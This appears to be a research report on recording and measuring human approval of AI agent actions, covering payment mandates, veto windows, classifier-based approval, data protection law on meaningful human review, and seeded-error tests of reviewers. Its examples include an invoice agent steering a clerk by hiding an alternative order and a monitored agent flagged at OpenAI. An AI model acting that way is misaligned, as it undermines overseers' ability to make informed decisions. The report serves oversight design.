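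The boundary of a rule written in ordinary language can also move when somebody rephrases it. Armesto and Kolb propose measuring this by comparing the actions permitted under two wordings with the same meaning. If one wording permits 80 actions, the other permits 90, and 70 are common to both, then 30 of the 100 actions permitted by either depend on the phrasing, and the pair scores 0.7 for stability. An autonomous share that relies on such a rule is therefore uncertain too.

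Permitted actions can also add up to something forbidden. An agent limited to $1,000 per payment could settle a $2,400 invoice in three payments of $800. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition *G* on the whole sequence, which covers, for example, cumulative risk and separation of duties (having different people prepare and approve a payment). They also allow a supervisor to approve a sequence that includes steps forbidden on their own. Their formula requires every step to be inside its own envelope, so such an approval fits the formula only if each step's envelope takes the approved sequence into account. Their paper is a conceptual proposal without new data, so the envelope is best used as a checklist of what a rule should specify. How well companies can enforce an envelope is still to be shown.

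An action authorized by a standing rule usually appears in the log as an ordinary tool call with no approval event, so it looks the same as an action that nobody authorized. To make the two distinguishable later, the log needs to record which version of the rule applied, who set it and when. A link to the current settings page is not enough, because the rule may have changed since.

### Buying now, or authorizing a later purchase

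Online shopping is a good test of these distinctions because one open protocol, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), records approval of a specific purchase and approval of a general intention as different objects. Google announced AP2 in September 2025. In April 2026, Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* introduced version 0.2, which added payments that an agent makes while the buyer is away. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, has since taken over the protocol. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, one of the alliance's working groups will continue developing AP2 alongside Verifiable Intent, a Mastercard framework for recording what users authorized.

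AP2 uses mandates, which are signed digital records that make any tampering detectable. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that provide and process the payment method. Either can be closed, meaning it applies to one finished cart, or open, meaning it sets limits for a cart that doesn't exist yet.

The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two modes. In "Human Present" mode, the buyer sees the final cart on a screen controlled by ordinary software, with no language model involved, and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The approval produces closed mandates, which the merchant checks against the cart, so the check would fail if the goods or the price had changed. This is per-action approval, and it leaves better evidence than most permission prompts do.

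In "Human Not Present" mode, the buyer approves open mandates and leaves. The agent later assembles a cart, signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The merchant and payment companies then check that the cart respects the buyer's limits. In the sample records in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the buyer authorizes the purchase of one pair of gold sneakers from one shop for at most $200, with an authorization that expires after an hour. The agent completes the purchase 19 seconds later for $199. The buyer has settled almost everything in that example, but another asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for up to $1,000. Version 0.2 has limits for merchants, items, amounts and dates, but none for "close to the main stage". Unless the mandate lists the acceptable tickets or a developer defines a new kind of limit, the agent has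 to judge which seats are close enough.

The same mode can involve different forms of authorization. An open mandate for a single purchase resembles approval of a plan, since it authorizes one task and leaves the details for later. But an open mandate can also permit repeat purchases, such as up to 12 monthly payments within a total budget of $1,000. This is a standing authorization, and a monthly grocery order under it would produce 12 purchases from one approval.

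The simplest way to tell the two modes apart is to check whether an open mandate came with the closed one. Counting closed mandates doesn't work, because merchants receive one in both modes. Looking for the buyer's own signature is less reliable, because AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign for a buyer after obtaining consent. The evidence is then only as trustworthy as the provider. A merchant also can't see everything the buyer authorized, because the agent protects privacy by revealing only the limits relevant to the purchase. A shop learns that it was on the buyer's list, but not which other shops were. The full rule therefore has to be recorded where the buyer signs it.

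A purchase can also start under an open mandate and end with direct approval. If the merchant can't tell whether the cart satisfies the buyer's limits, it can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the final cart. The purchase should then count as directly approved by a person, and the record should keep the earlier open mandate.

Most payment data is still far less detailed. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that merchants, card issuers and card networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, the technical body responsible for the chip-card specifications, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. Until such a framework is widely used, a bank's records alone will rarely show whether a cardholder approved the specific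 purchase or only the agent's limits.

### When silence counts as a yes

Some systems use a veto window, in which they announce an action and then carry it out unless someone objects in time. This differs from per-action approval because nobody has to say yes, and from a standing rule because the system notifies someone of each specific action.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has built the idea into CPT, the set of codes that US physicians use to report their services. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the panel in charge of the codes revised in May 2026, sorts autonomous software into three levels:

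- At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician or other qualified professional has to implement or reject it.
- At Level II, the software must allow "a reasonable opportunity to negate the impending action" before it happens, for example by means of an alert.
- At Level III, the software starts treatment decisions automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes.

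Level II is the veto window, and Level I is ordinary approval. The AMA still calls Level I software autonomous because it reaches its conclusion without a physician's involvement. A hospital that used only Level I software could therefore truthfully report that all of its software was autonomous and that none of the software's recommendations took effect without a physician's approval. At Level III, no one approves the individual action in advance. A physician's decision to put a patient on the software could count as standing authorization, while the reviews of its performance that the AMA expects over several interventions are supervision.

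Older records need careful reading because the AMA's earlier definition of Level II software could cover both software that waited for a physician's approval and software that proceeded unless a physician objected. AMA's *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, the earlier text, described the software as offering an opportunity for override but noted that it "may require" a physician's action to implement. The revision drops the "may require" clause and puts the opportunity to object before implementation. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the panel has accepted 43 codes classified under the taxonomy, including some for software that isn't autonomous. These codes classify what the software does, so they can't show whether a physician saw an alert in a particular case.

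Silence during a veto window can mean that the person read the notice and agreed, or that they were on holiday. The record therefore needs to show when the notice was sent, whether it arrived, whether anyone opened it, the deadline, any answer and when the action took effect. Suppose an agent announces 100 payments. A clerk stops 6, explicitly approves 10 and doesn't respond to the other 84. Of the 94 payments that go out, 84 (89%) are autonomous if silence doesn't count as approval, and none are if it does. The log should record the 10 explicit answers as per-action approvals.

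### When a model gives the yes

In automated approval, a program or another AI model decides whether the action may go ahead, and the person usually sees nothing. In Cursor's Auto-review, for example, allowlists and sandboxing (running a command in a restricted environment) handle many commands first. For commands that need judgment, a small classifier model compares the proposed action with the user's request, reads project files if necessary, and then allows or blocks it. If it blocks the action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer route without involving the user.

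According to Gomes and McPeak, the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in this mode lead to at least one interruption of the user. Neither figure is the share of actions that a person approved. The 4% excludes actions that the allowlists and sandbox handled, and the 7% is a share of chats, each of which may contain one action or hundreds. If the classifier reviews 1,000 actions and blocks 40, the other 960 go ahead with the classifier's approval, not a person's. Some of the 40 may reach a person, and others may return in a different form as new actions for the classifier to review.

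The model can also decide the same case differently on different runs. In testing, the classifier allowed some cases six times out of ten and blocked them the other four. The team took this as a sign that the policy or prompt needed to be clearer, and tightened the instructions. A log entry that reads "approved by policy" is therefore not enough. It also needs the versions of the model and its instructions, and the reason the model gave.

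Usually, a person decided earlier to turn on the feature that lets the model decide. That decision is a standing authorization, and the record should name whoever made it. Auto-review is now the default for new Cursor users, so for many of them the company made the decision, and "enabled by user" would be misleading.

Standing authorization can be hard to distinguish from automated approval, since software enforces most rules. If the program only checks a limit that a person set, such as $1,000, the person's rule is the authorization. If the program also determines something the rule leaves open, such as whether a payment looks unusual, the record should show automated approval as well.

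### Coding the records

Each authorization should have its own entry, linked to every action it covers, because a single "approved" column on the action loses too much information. The entry should record which person or model gave the authorization, when they gave it, what they had in view at the time, and the scope of what they approved. It should also record the form of authorization, using the codes below.

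| Code | Use it when | Keep with it |
|---|---|---|
| ACTION | A person said yes to this action | The inputs on screen and fingerprints of any files it runs |
| RESULT | A person approved the finished output before this effect | The approved and released versions |
| PLAN | A person approved a plan that names this action | The plan's text and the matching step |
| BATCH-OPENED | A person opened this item, then approved the list | The batch identifier and the time of opening |
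| BATCH-UNOPENED | A person approved the list without opening this item | The batch size, and how the person chose any sample |
| RULE | The action met a rule that a person had set | The rule's version, author and date |
| SILENCE | A notice went out and nobody objected in time | The notice, proof of delivery and the deadline |
| MODEL | A program or model judged the action acceptable | Its version, its reason and who enabled it |
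| NONE | Nothing covered the action before it took effect | The log entry for the action |

Whether the person had the time and knowledge to refuse is a separate question and needs its own field.

An action often has several codes. Suppose a clerk approves a morning plan that includes paying a known supplier $800. The payment is also within the company's $1,000 rule, and a classifier clears it before it runs, so it is coded PLAN, RULE and MODEL. A further field should show which of these released the payment, meaning which one the system waited for. If the harness lets through anything under $1,000, the rule released it, and the agent would have paid without the plan. If the company requires both the clerk's approval and a payment below the limit, the limit only narrows what the clerk can approve, and the clerk's approval released the payment. A company would need this information before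 deciding whether to end its morning plan reviews.

When an analysis has room for only one code per action, the reasonable choice is the code for the human approval that showed the person most of the action before it took effect. The table roughly follows this order, except that BATCH-OPENED belongs next to ACTION. SILENCE ranks below RULE because someone explicitly approved the rule. The order of PLAN and BATCH-UNOPENED is debatable, because a plan describes an action that doesn't exist yet, while an unopened item exists but nobody has looked at it. Analysts can reverse these two later if the full set of codes is kept.

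An authorization counts only if it covered the action when the action took effect. A $1,200 payment isn't coded RULE if the rule's limit is $1,000, and a purchase isn't coded PLAN if the plan expired the day before. Approval given after the action takes effect is recorded as a review. If a person refused and the action happened anyway, the refusal needs its own code, because NONE would hide the most serious case in the log.

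An explicit check is also needed when a clerk approves a plan and the agent gives part of it to a sub-agent, because the approval carries over only if its scope allows delegation. Version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover passing mandates from one shopping agent to another, so a buyer's mandate shouldn't be assumed to authorize a second agent's purchases. Within a single company, it is enough to state in the rule or plan whether the agent may delegate, and to copy the parent's codes to the sub-agent's actions only if it may.

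## Deciding when a human approval counts

An approval is meaningful if the person giving it has the information, time, competence and power to refuse, and uses them in deciding. A log entry that a clerk clicked "approve" on a payment doesn't show whether the clerk read the invoice, knew what a bad one looks like or was free to say no. Most of the existing tests for meaningful approval come from European data protection law, because courts and regulators there have had to decide whether people played any real part in decisions about loans and jobs.

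Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only a small part of what agents do, because it applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rejecting a freelance translator's invoice as fraudulent might qualify, but paying a stationery company does not. For most agent actions, a measurer therefore uses the legal tests only as definitions, and an approval that passes them is not evidence of legal compliance.

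### More than a token gesture

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing". The word "solely" could let a company avoid the rule by employing someone to click through the software's results. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, addressed this in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), under which a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

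A measurer can check authority and competence once for each reviewer. The invoice system's permission settings show whether the clerk can refuse a payment, and a trial refusal shows whether the payment then stops. Training records give some indication of competence. The measurer needs to check influence and use of the data separately for each approval. If the clerk's screen showed only the agent's summary, "Matches order 2208, OK to pay", and the clerk never opened the order, the clerk did not consider the relevant data.

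Reviewers also need to be confident that they won't be penalized for overriding the software, according to Data Protection Report's (2019) summary of the views of the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO also warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. If an agent handles 98 of 100 invoices correctly, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 98 times, and a reviewer who never looks agrees 100 times. That difference is too small to distinguish careful review from careless review, so a high agreement rate is a reason to ask for evidence of assessment but doesn't prove that there was none.

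### Reviews that Uber could not prove

Amsterdam's appeal court ruled on token human review in April 2023, in cases drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one ruling, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without speaking to any of them. The drivers asked for the information behind the decisions, and the court had to determine whether they were solely automated. Uber said that staff on a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after the software flagged possible fraud.

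The court found that Uber had not shown this work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber gave no examples or numbers of cases in which the team contacted a blocked driver and then decided on the basis of the conversation. It also failed to make the reviewers' qualifications clear, according to the AI Incident Database. Eurofound, an EU agency, says the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" argument. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the court found for only three of the four plaintiffs and held that the fourth had not sufficiently shown that Uber was wrong to refuse the request.

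The court found that Uber couldn't prove its staff in Kraków had reviewed cases carefully, but it did not establish that they were careless. A measurer can apply the same burden of proof and count an approval as meaningful only when records support it. This excludes careful reviews that nobody documented, so the resulting share of autonomous actions is an upper limit. The most useful records are the ones Uber lacked, such as those showing when a reviewer reversed the software's finding and what else the reviewer consulted.

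In the parallel case against Ola, which WageIndicator also summarizes, drivers wanted to see their fraud probability scores and earning profiles and to know how Ola allocated rides. Across the Uber and Ola cases, the court treated fraud scoring, ride allocation and deactivation as automated decisions, so a company that counted only deactivations would miss most of them.

A later case against Uber depends even more on the choice of unit. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority considered temporary suspensions for suspected fraud fully automated, along with temporary and permanent deactivations for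 low customer ratings. In a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Uber replied that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Both accounts can be true for fraud, because software may have imposed the suspension and a person may have reviewed the permanent ban, but they contradict each other on permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

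If an agent freezes a supplier's account and a manager decides a week later whether to drop the supplier, the freeze and the decision need separate entries. A human made the decision, but the freeze took effect without any approval.

### When the score is the decision

A reviewer can also come in too late, after an earlier step has settled the result. The EU's highest court considered this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for her data. The company told her the score but would not disclose how it weighted the inputs, and it argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

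Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that software produced SCHUFA's score. The harder question, Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, was whether a score is a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that where the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, producing it is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, it reasoned, SCHUFA would owe applicants no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank generally couldn't explain the score because it didn't have the information.

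For measurement, the judgment changes the unit from the refusal to the score that precedes it. Suppose the invoice agent gives every freelancer's invoice a fraud score from 0 to 100, and a clerk refuses 39 of the 40 invoices that score above 80. If the unit is the refusal and the clerk's click counts as human approval, none of the 39 refusals was autonomous, but all 39 were if the score was the decision.

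The court set no percentage above which a person "draws strongly" on a score, so a measurer has to choose a threshold and publish it. Comparing decisions above and below the score's cut-off helps to measure this reliance. If a clerk refuses 39 of 40 high-scoring invoices but only 2 of 900 low-scoring ones, either the clerk is following the score closely or the score is very accurate. To tell which, the measurer has to find out whether the clerk looked at anything besides the score.

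Moving the unit can also cause double counting. The CJEU left open the possibility that the bank's refusal is also an automated decision, so both companies could count the same rejected applicant. As with work passed to another company's sub-agent, a combined total should count the refusal only once.

### The UK's two tests

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The provision has been fully in force since February 5, 2026. It restricts fewer automated decisions than Article 22 does, mainly those that use sensitive data such as health records, but it requires safeguards for all significant ones, including a way to contest them and obtain human intervention. The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, but it lets the government specify by regulation which cases qualify,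 so the official count of automated decisions could change without any change in practice.

ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft of the regulator's guidance on automated decision-making, fills in the details. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
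- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks; and
- take account of the data and factors behind it.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, since that happens long before any particular decision. By this standard, only the items coded BATCH-OPENED in an approved batch could pass.

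For the intelligence services, the same Act has a much weaker test. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A clerk who clicks "approve" without reading had that opportunity. A company whose clerks usually approve payments this way could truthfully report that people were involved in all of its payments or in hardly any, depending on which part of the Act it used to count them.

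The ICO's criteria may still change. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that the guidance will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and its November 13 report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still lists the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO also asked companies to submit evidence on AI agents, including on logging, by November 20 (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).

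### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act focuses instead on whether people can intervene. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Companies must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They generally don't have to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

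These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only pays business suppliers would probably not be high-risk.

Even so, the ability to stop an agent is worth measuring for any system, and speed is the most important thing to measure. If the invoice agent makes 20 payments a minute and the clerk needs three minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent, 60 payments go out first. A stop button is much more useful for an agent that queues its payments until evening.

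### Formal authority and real influence

A person who has the right to refuse may not be able to use it. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes a case, documented by the EU's data protection supervisor, in which advisors had formal authority to override a system's classifications. They often couldn't intervene effectively because of heavy workloads, too little training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organization. An access list would still have shown that all of them had the power to refuse.

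Companies' own descriptions of their systems are not much more reliable. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded, according to Chambers, that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy reports that many of the employers had described their tools as decision support. The interviews don't establish how common this mistake is across the economy, but they are a good reason not to accept a company's claim that "a human makes the final decision" as data.

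The person who gives final approval may have less influence over a decision than the person or system that prepares the options. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue that a system that selects the hypotheses and evidence can shape a research decision without any right to approve it. In their view, human approval is substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and any objections, request further checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone else. Otherwise, approval may become a formality, and the approver may be blamed for outcomes they could not have controlled.

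The invoice agent has the same kind of influence. Suppose a bill could match either a $4,000 order or a $4,600 order, and the agent shows the clerk only the second. The clerk compares the $4,600 bill with the $4,600 order and approves it. The clerk worked carefully and had full authority, but the agent made the important choice of which order to match. The record should therefore include the alternatives the agent found and left out. Adding the agent's explanation or a confidence score doesn't solve the problem, since Zheng, Pan and Lan note that such information has not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI.

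### Meaningful human control

Philosophers faced the same problem with autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" over these weapons without agreeing on what it meant. Requiring a soldier to press a button was clearly not enough if the soldier knew nothing about the target. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control, building on an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that account, people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own.

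The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. "System" here includes the people and procedures around the machine. The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognizes that others may rightly hold them responsible.

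Tracking can be tested fairly directly. A company can list the facts that ought to stop a payment, such as goods that never arrived, a duplicate bill or bank details that changed last week. It can then change one fact at a time in a set of trial invoices and check whether the payment stops. If the agent pays for goods that never arrived, the system fails to track that reason, even if it handles duplicates well.

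To test tracing, the company has to name someone and ask them what the agent does with an invoice that has no order, which mistakes it makes most often, and who answers to the supplier if something goes wrong. If the manager who wrote the payment rule has left, or the company has switched to a model that the manager never examined, the condition is not met until someone competent takes over.

A standing rule can meet both conditions even if no one sees the individual payments. Suppose a finance manager lets the agent pay known suppliers up to $1,000 if the goods have arrived and the bank details haven't changed in 30 days. The manager has tested the agent, reads a monthly report and answers for mistakes. The payments respond to the company's reasons and trace back to someone who understands the agent.

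A hurried approval can fail both tests. A clerk who approves 60 payments in two minutes spends two seconds on each and would have approved them even if none of the goods had arrived. The clerk's name is in the log, but the clerk couldn't explain any of the payments. The system as a whole may still pass if the agent's own checks stop the bad payments and the finance manager answers for the result. In that case, the control comes from those checks and the manager, and the clerk's approval adds none.

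The two conditions are hard to use for measurement because both come in degrees, and there is no natural point at which control becomes meaningful. The result also depends on whose reasons the system tracks. A company short of cash may want its agent to pay small suppliers as late as possible, and an agent that did so would track the company's wishes while ignoring the suppliers' fair claim to prompt payment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to moral reasons, so obedience to the owner is not enough. Anyone who uses the test should publish the list of reasons they expect the system to track.

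### Does a standing rule count as human approval?

One side of the dispute holds that only a decision on the particular case counts. The ICO's draft is close to this position, since it requires a review of every decision before it takes effect. The main argument is that no rule anticipates every fact. If an invoice is late because the supplier's office flooded, a reviewer can make an exception that whoever wrote the rule never considered. Another argument is that people affected by a decision can be heard only about their own case. The drivers in Amsterdam complained that nobody had listened to them before Uber applied its fraud policy, not that the policy existed.

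The other side starts from how organizations already work. Armesto and Kolb argue that institutions delegate authority by ratifying rules, not by approving every action. A finance director who sets a spending limit does not sign each purchase below it, and few people would say that humans no longer control the company's spending. Approving everything also uses up attention. Spending four minutes on each of 1,000 invoices a month takes about 67 hours, so in practice a busy clerk will start approving them without checking them properly. If a rule handles 940 of them, spending 15 minutes on each of the other 60 takes 15 hours and gives the difficult cases far more thought. Anthropic's argument that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters also supports this view.

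Being able to intervene helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, which weakens that last argument. A clerk who can stop the agent but never looks at it has no more effect than one who approves actions without reading them. Nor does being able to intervene help with a payment that nobody can reverse. Armesto and Kolb also use "authorized" only to mean permitted under an explicit policy, which may itself be bad.

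Distinguishing permission from decision, as the GDPR already does, resolves much of the disagreement. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions if a law authorizes them, if a contract requires them or if the person has explicitly consented. Someone has given permission in advance, but the decisions are still automated. Similarly, a company that sets a standing rule for payments permits each payment made under it, but no person decides on the individual payment.

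The ICO's draft does count a decision as human when software only applies a simple rule set in advance. If a business chooses which payment cards to accept and software rejects the others, the business made the decision. "Pay the monthly rent of $2,000 to this account" fits this exception because it leaves the agent nothing to evaluate. "Pay known suppliers up to $1,000" fits less well, even though it is worded just as simply, because the invoice agent first has to work out from an emailed PDF who sent the bill, what it is for and whether the goods arrived. The more of this the agent has to judge, the less of the decision the manager made in advance.

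A figure for how much AI does on its own should therefore count a payment as human-approved only if a person approved that particular payment. Counting rule-based payments as human-approved would hide the autonomous activity the figure is meant to measure. Some of these payments are still controlled, however, so those made under a sound rule need a separate line.

The table applies both views to the invoice agent.

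| What happened | Only the particular case counts | Sound rules count too |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note, then approves it | Yes | Yes |
| The clerk approves 22 payments in under a minute without opening any | No | No |
| The agent pays under the finance manager's tested rule | No | Yes |
| The agent pays under the same rule after the manager has left and nobody has taken over | No | No |
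| The agent announces a payment, and the clerk lets the deadline pass | Only if records show that the clerk reviewed it | Yes, if someone tested and owns the rule behind it |
| The clerk refuses every invoice that scores above 80 without looking further | No, the score was the decision | Only if someone tested and owns the cut-off |
| The clerk finds a wrong payment the next morning and recovers the money | No, the review came too late | No, unless a sound rule had covered the payment |

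Suppose that of 100 payments, 70 go out under the manager's rule, 22 after a hurried click and 8 after a proper review. If any click counts as approval but rules don't, the autonomous share is 70%. If only a meaningful approval of the particular case counts, the share is 92%. If the sound rule counts too, but hurried clicks still don't, it is 22%. The two sides of the dispute over delegation disagree about the 70 payments made under the rule, but they agree that the 22 hurried clicks don't count as approval.

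### A checklist for each approval

An approval is meaningful if the answer to each of the first six questions is yes. If the records don't show the answer to one of them, the approval should be marked "unproven" and not counted as meaningful. The last question applies only to standing rules, and actions that pass it belong on a separate line. Access settings and logs are enough to answer most of the questions, but finding out whether reviewers catch mistakes requires a test with planted errors.

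1. Did the approval come before the action took effect, while a refusal could still stop it?
2. Could the approver refuse without asking anyone else and without being penalized?
3. Did the approver understand the work and the agent's usual mistakes?
4. Did the approver open the underlying evidence, not just the agent's summary of it?
5. Was there enough time to read that evidence?
6. Was the result still open, or had an earlier score or selection by the agent already settled it?
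7. If a standing rule released the action, did the action fit the rule, does the agent stop when a relevant fact changes, and does a named person who understands the agent answer for it today?

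## Testing whether approvers really review

Careful and careless approvals leave almost the same record unless the invoice is wrong. An analyst can check the log for signs that the clerk read the invoice, which takes little effort but is inconclusive, or plant some wrong invoices and count how many the clerk refuses.

### Signs of review in the log

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the nonprofit MLCommons, lists several of these traces, including the time reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen showed the specific account or record the action would affect.

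A record that the clerk opened the order behind an invoice is some evidence of review, but the clerk may not have read the order, and some software opens every attachment automatically. A careful clerk may also leave no such record, because a good approval screen may already show the order beside the invoice.

An edit shows that somebody engaged with the content, but a clerk who tidies every date and never checks an amount will have a high edit rate. Counting only edits to the payee, the amount or the bank account avoids this problem. Even then, the rate falls as the agent improves, so a drop from 10% to 2% could mean that the clerks stopped looking or that they had less to correct.

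A very short approval time is good evidence that no review took place, since nobody can compare an invoice with an order in two seconds, but a long one is only weak evidence of a review because the clerk may have been doing something else. It also matters which interval the log measures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until 2.5 hours after that. A log with only the times of the flag and the shutdown would make the reviewer look slow, even though the review started almost at once.

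An analyst can learn more from comparing one person's review times across different items than from any average. A clerk who spends four seconds on a $40 stationery bill may know the supplier well. If the same clerk spends four seconds on a $9,000 bill from a supplier the company has never used, it is hard to believe that the clerk considered either one. These comparisons work best before anyone sets targets for review times, because a clerk who knows about the timer can leave each invoice open for a minute and look at something else.

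### 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known case of timed approvals predates today's agents. In March 2023, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna were signing off in batches on claim denials proposed by software. The software, called PxDx, proposed a denial when the procedure on a claim wasn't on Cigna's list of acceptable procedures for the patient's diagnosis. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

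An average review time limits how many careful reviews there can be among many instant ones. If the mean time is *m*, at most a fraction *m*/*t* of the cases can have taken *t* or longer. With a mean of 1.2 seconds, at most 12% of the claims got at least ten seconds of a doctor's time, and at most 1% got at least two minutes. The same bound can be calculated for a company that publishes only its total number of approvals and the total hours its staff spent on them.

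Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. Both points defend the list of procedures more than the doctors' review. If the list is sound, the denials should be counted on the separate line for standing rules, and the doctors' signatures add nothing to them. Patients sued in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing among other things that their plans had promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed.

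### Why a 93% approval rate proves little

Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic links the figure to "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the rate at 97%. Neither post specifies which users or what period its figure covers, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that people became less careful.

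Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the approval rate isn't enough to establish it. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are bad. One refuses all 50, along with 20 good ones that looked odd. The other refuses 7% at random without reading anything. Both have an approval rate of 93%.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals refused | 50 of 50 | 3.5 of 50 |
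| Good proposals refused | 20 of 950 | 66.5 of 950 |
| Total approved | 930 (93%) | 930 (93%) |
| Bad proposals approved | 0 | 46.5 |

The reason is that a refusal rate mixes three quantities. If *b* is the share of proposals that are bad, *d* the share of bad ones that the reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of good ones that the reviewer refuses, then

refusal rate = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*.

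An analyst can get only the left side from a log. To find *d*, the number that matters, the analyst also needs to know which proposals were bad, and the company relies on the reviewer to identify those.

A reviewer can't catch more bad proposals than they refuse in total, so the formula limits *d* to at most the refusal rate divided by *b*. If 5% of proposals are bad and the reviewer approves 97%, the reviewer catches at most 60% of the bad ones. An approval rate can therefore rule out careful review when errors are common. Ruling it out for Claude Code would require an estimate of how many of the prompted commands were dangerous, and Anthropic accepts that most were probably safe and routine.

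The August post contains a better clue. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently do refuse when the question seems worth their attention. The comparison is still imperfect because rejecting a plan is often just a way to ask for a change.

### How to run a seeded error test

A seeded error test adds proposals known in advance to be bad, which the log doesn't contain. Other industries with tired reviewers and rare but serious errors already use such tests. As Pistillo and colleagues note, the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto live X-ray feeds at airports and measures how often its officers spot them. US clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside real patient samples or face sanctions. Only the tester knows the correct results for the test samples in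 advance. The airport test is closer to what an approver needs, because the false images appear during the officers' ordinary work.

For the clerk who approves an agent's payments, the test could run like this:

1. Choose errors that would matter and that the clerk could detect from the available records, such as a duplicate bill, a new bank account for an old supplier or goods that never arrived. The agent's own past mistakes are the best source.
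2. Decide in advance what counts as a catch. Refusing the payment or querying the planted error should count. Correcting a typo in the same invoice and then approving it should not.
3. Put the planted invoices into the clerk's normal queue at random times, in the agent's usual format, with some of them late in long sessions.
4. Block each planted payment whatever the clerk answers.
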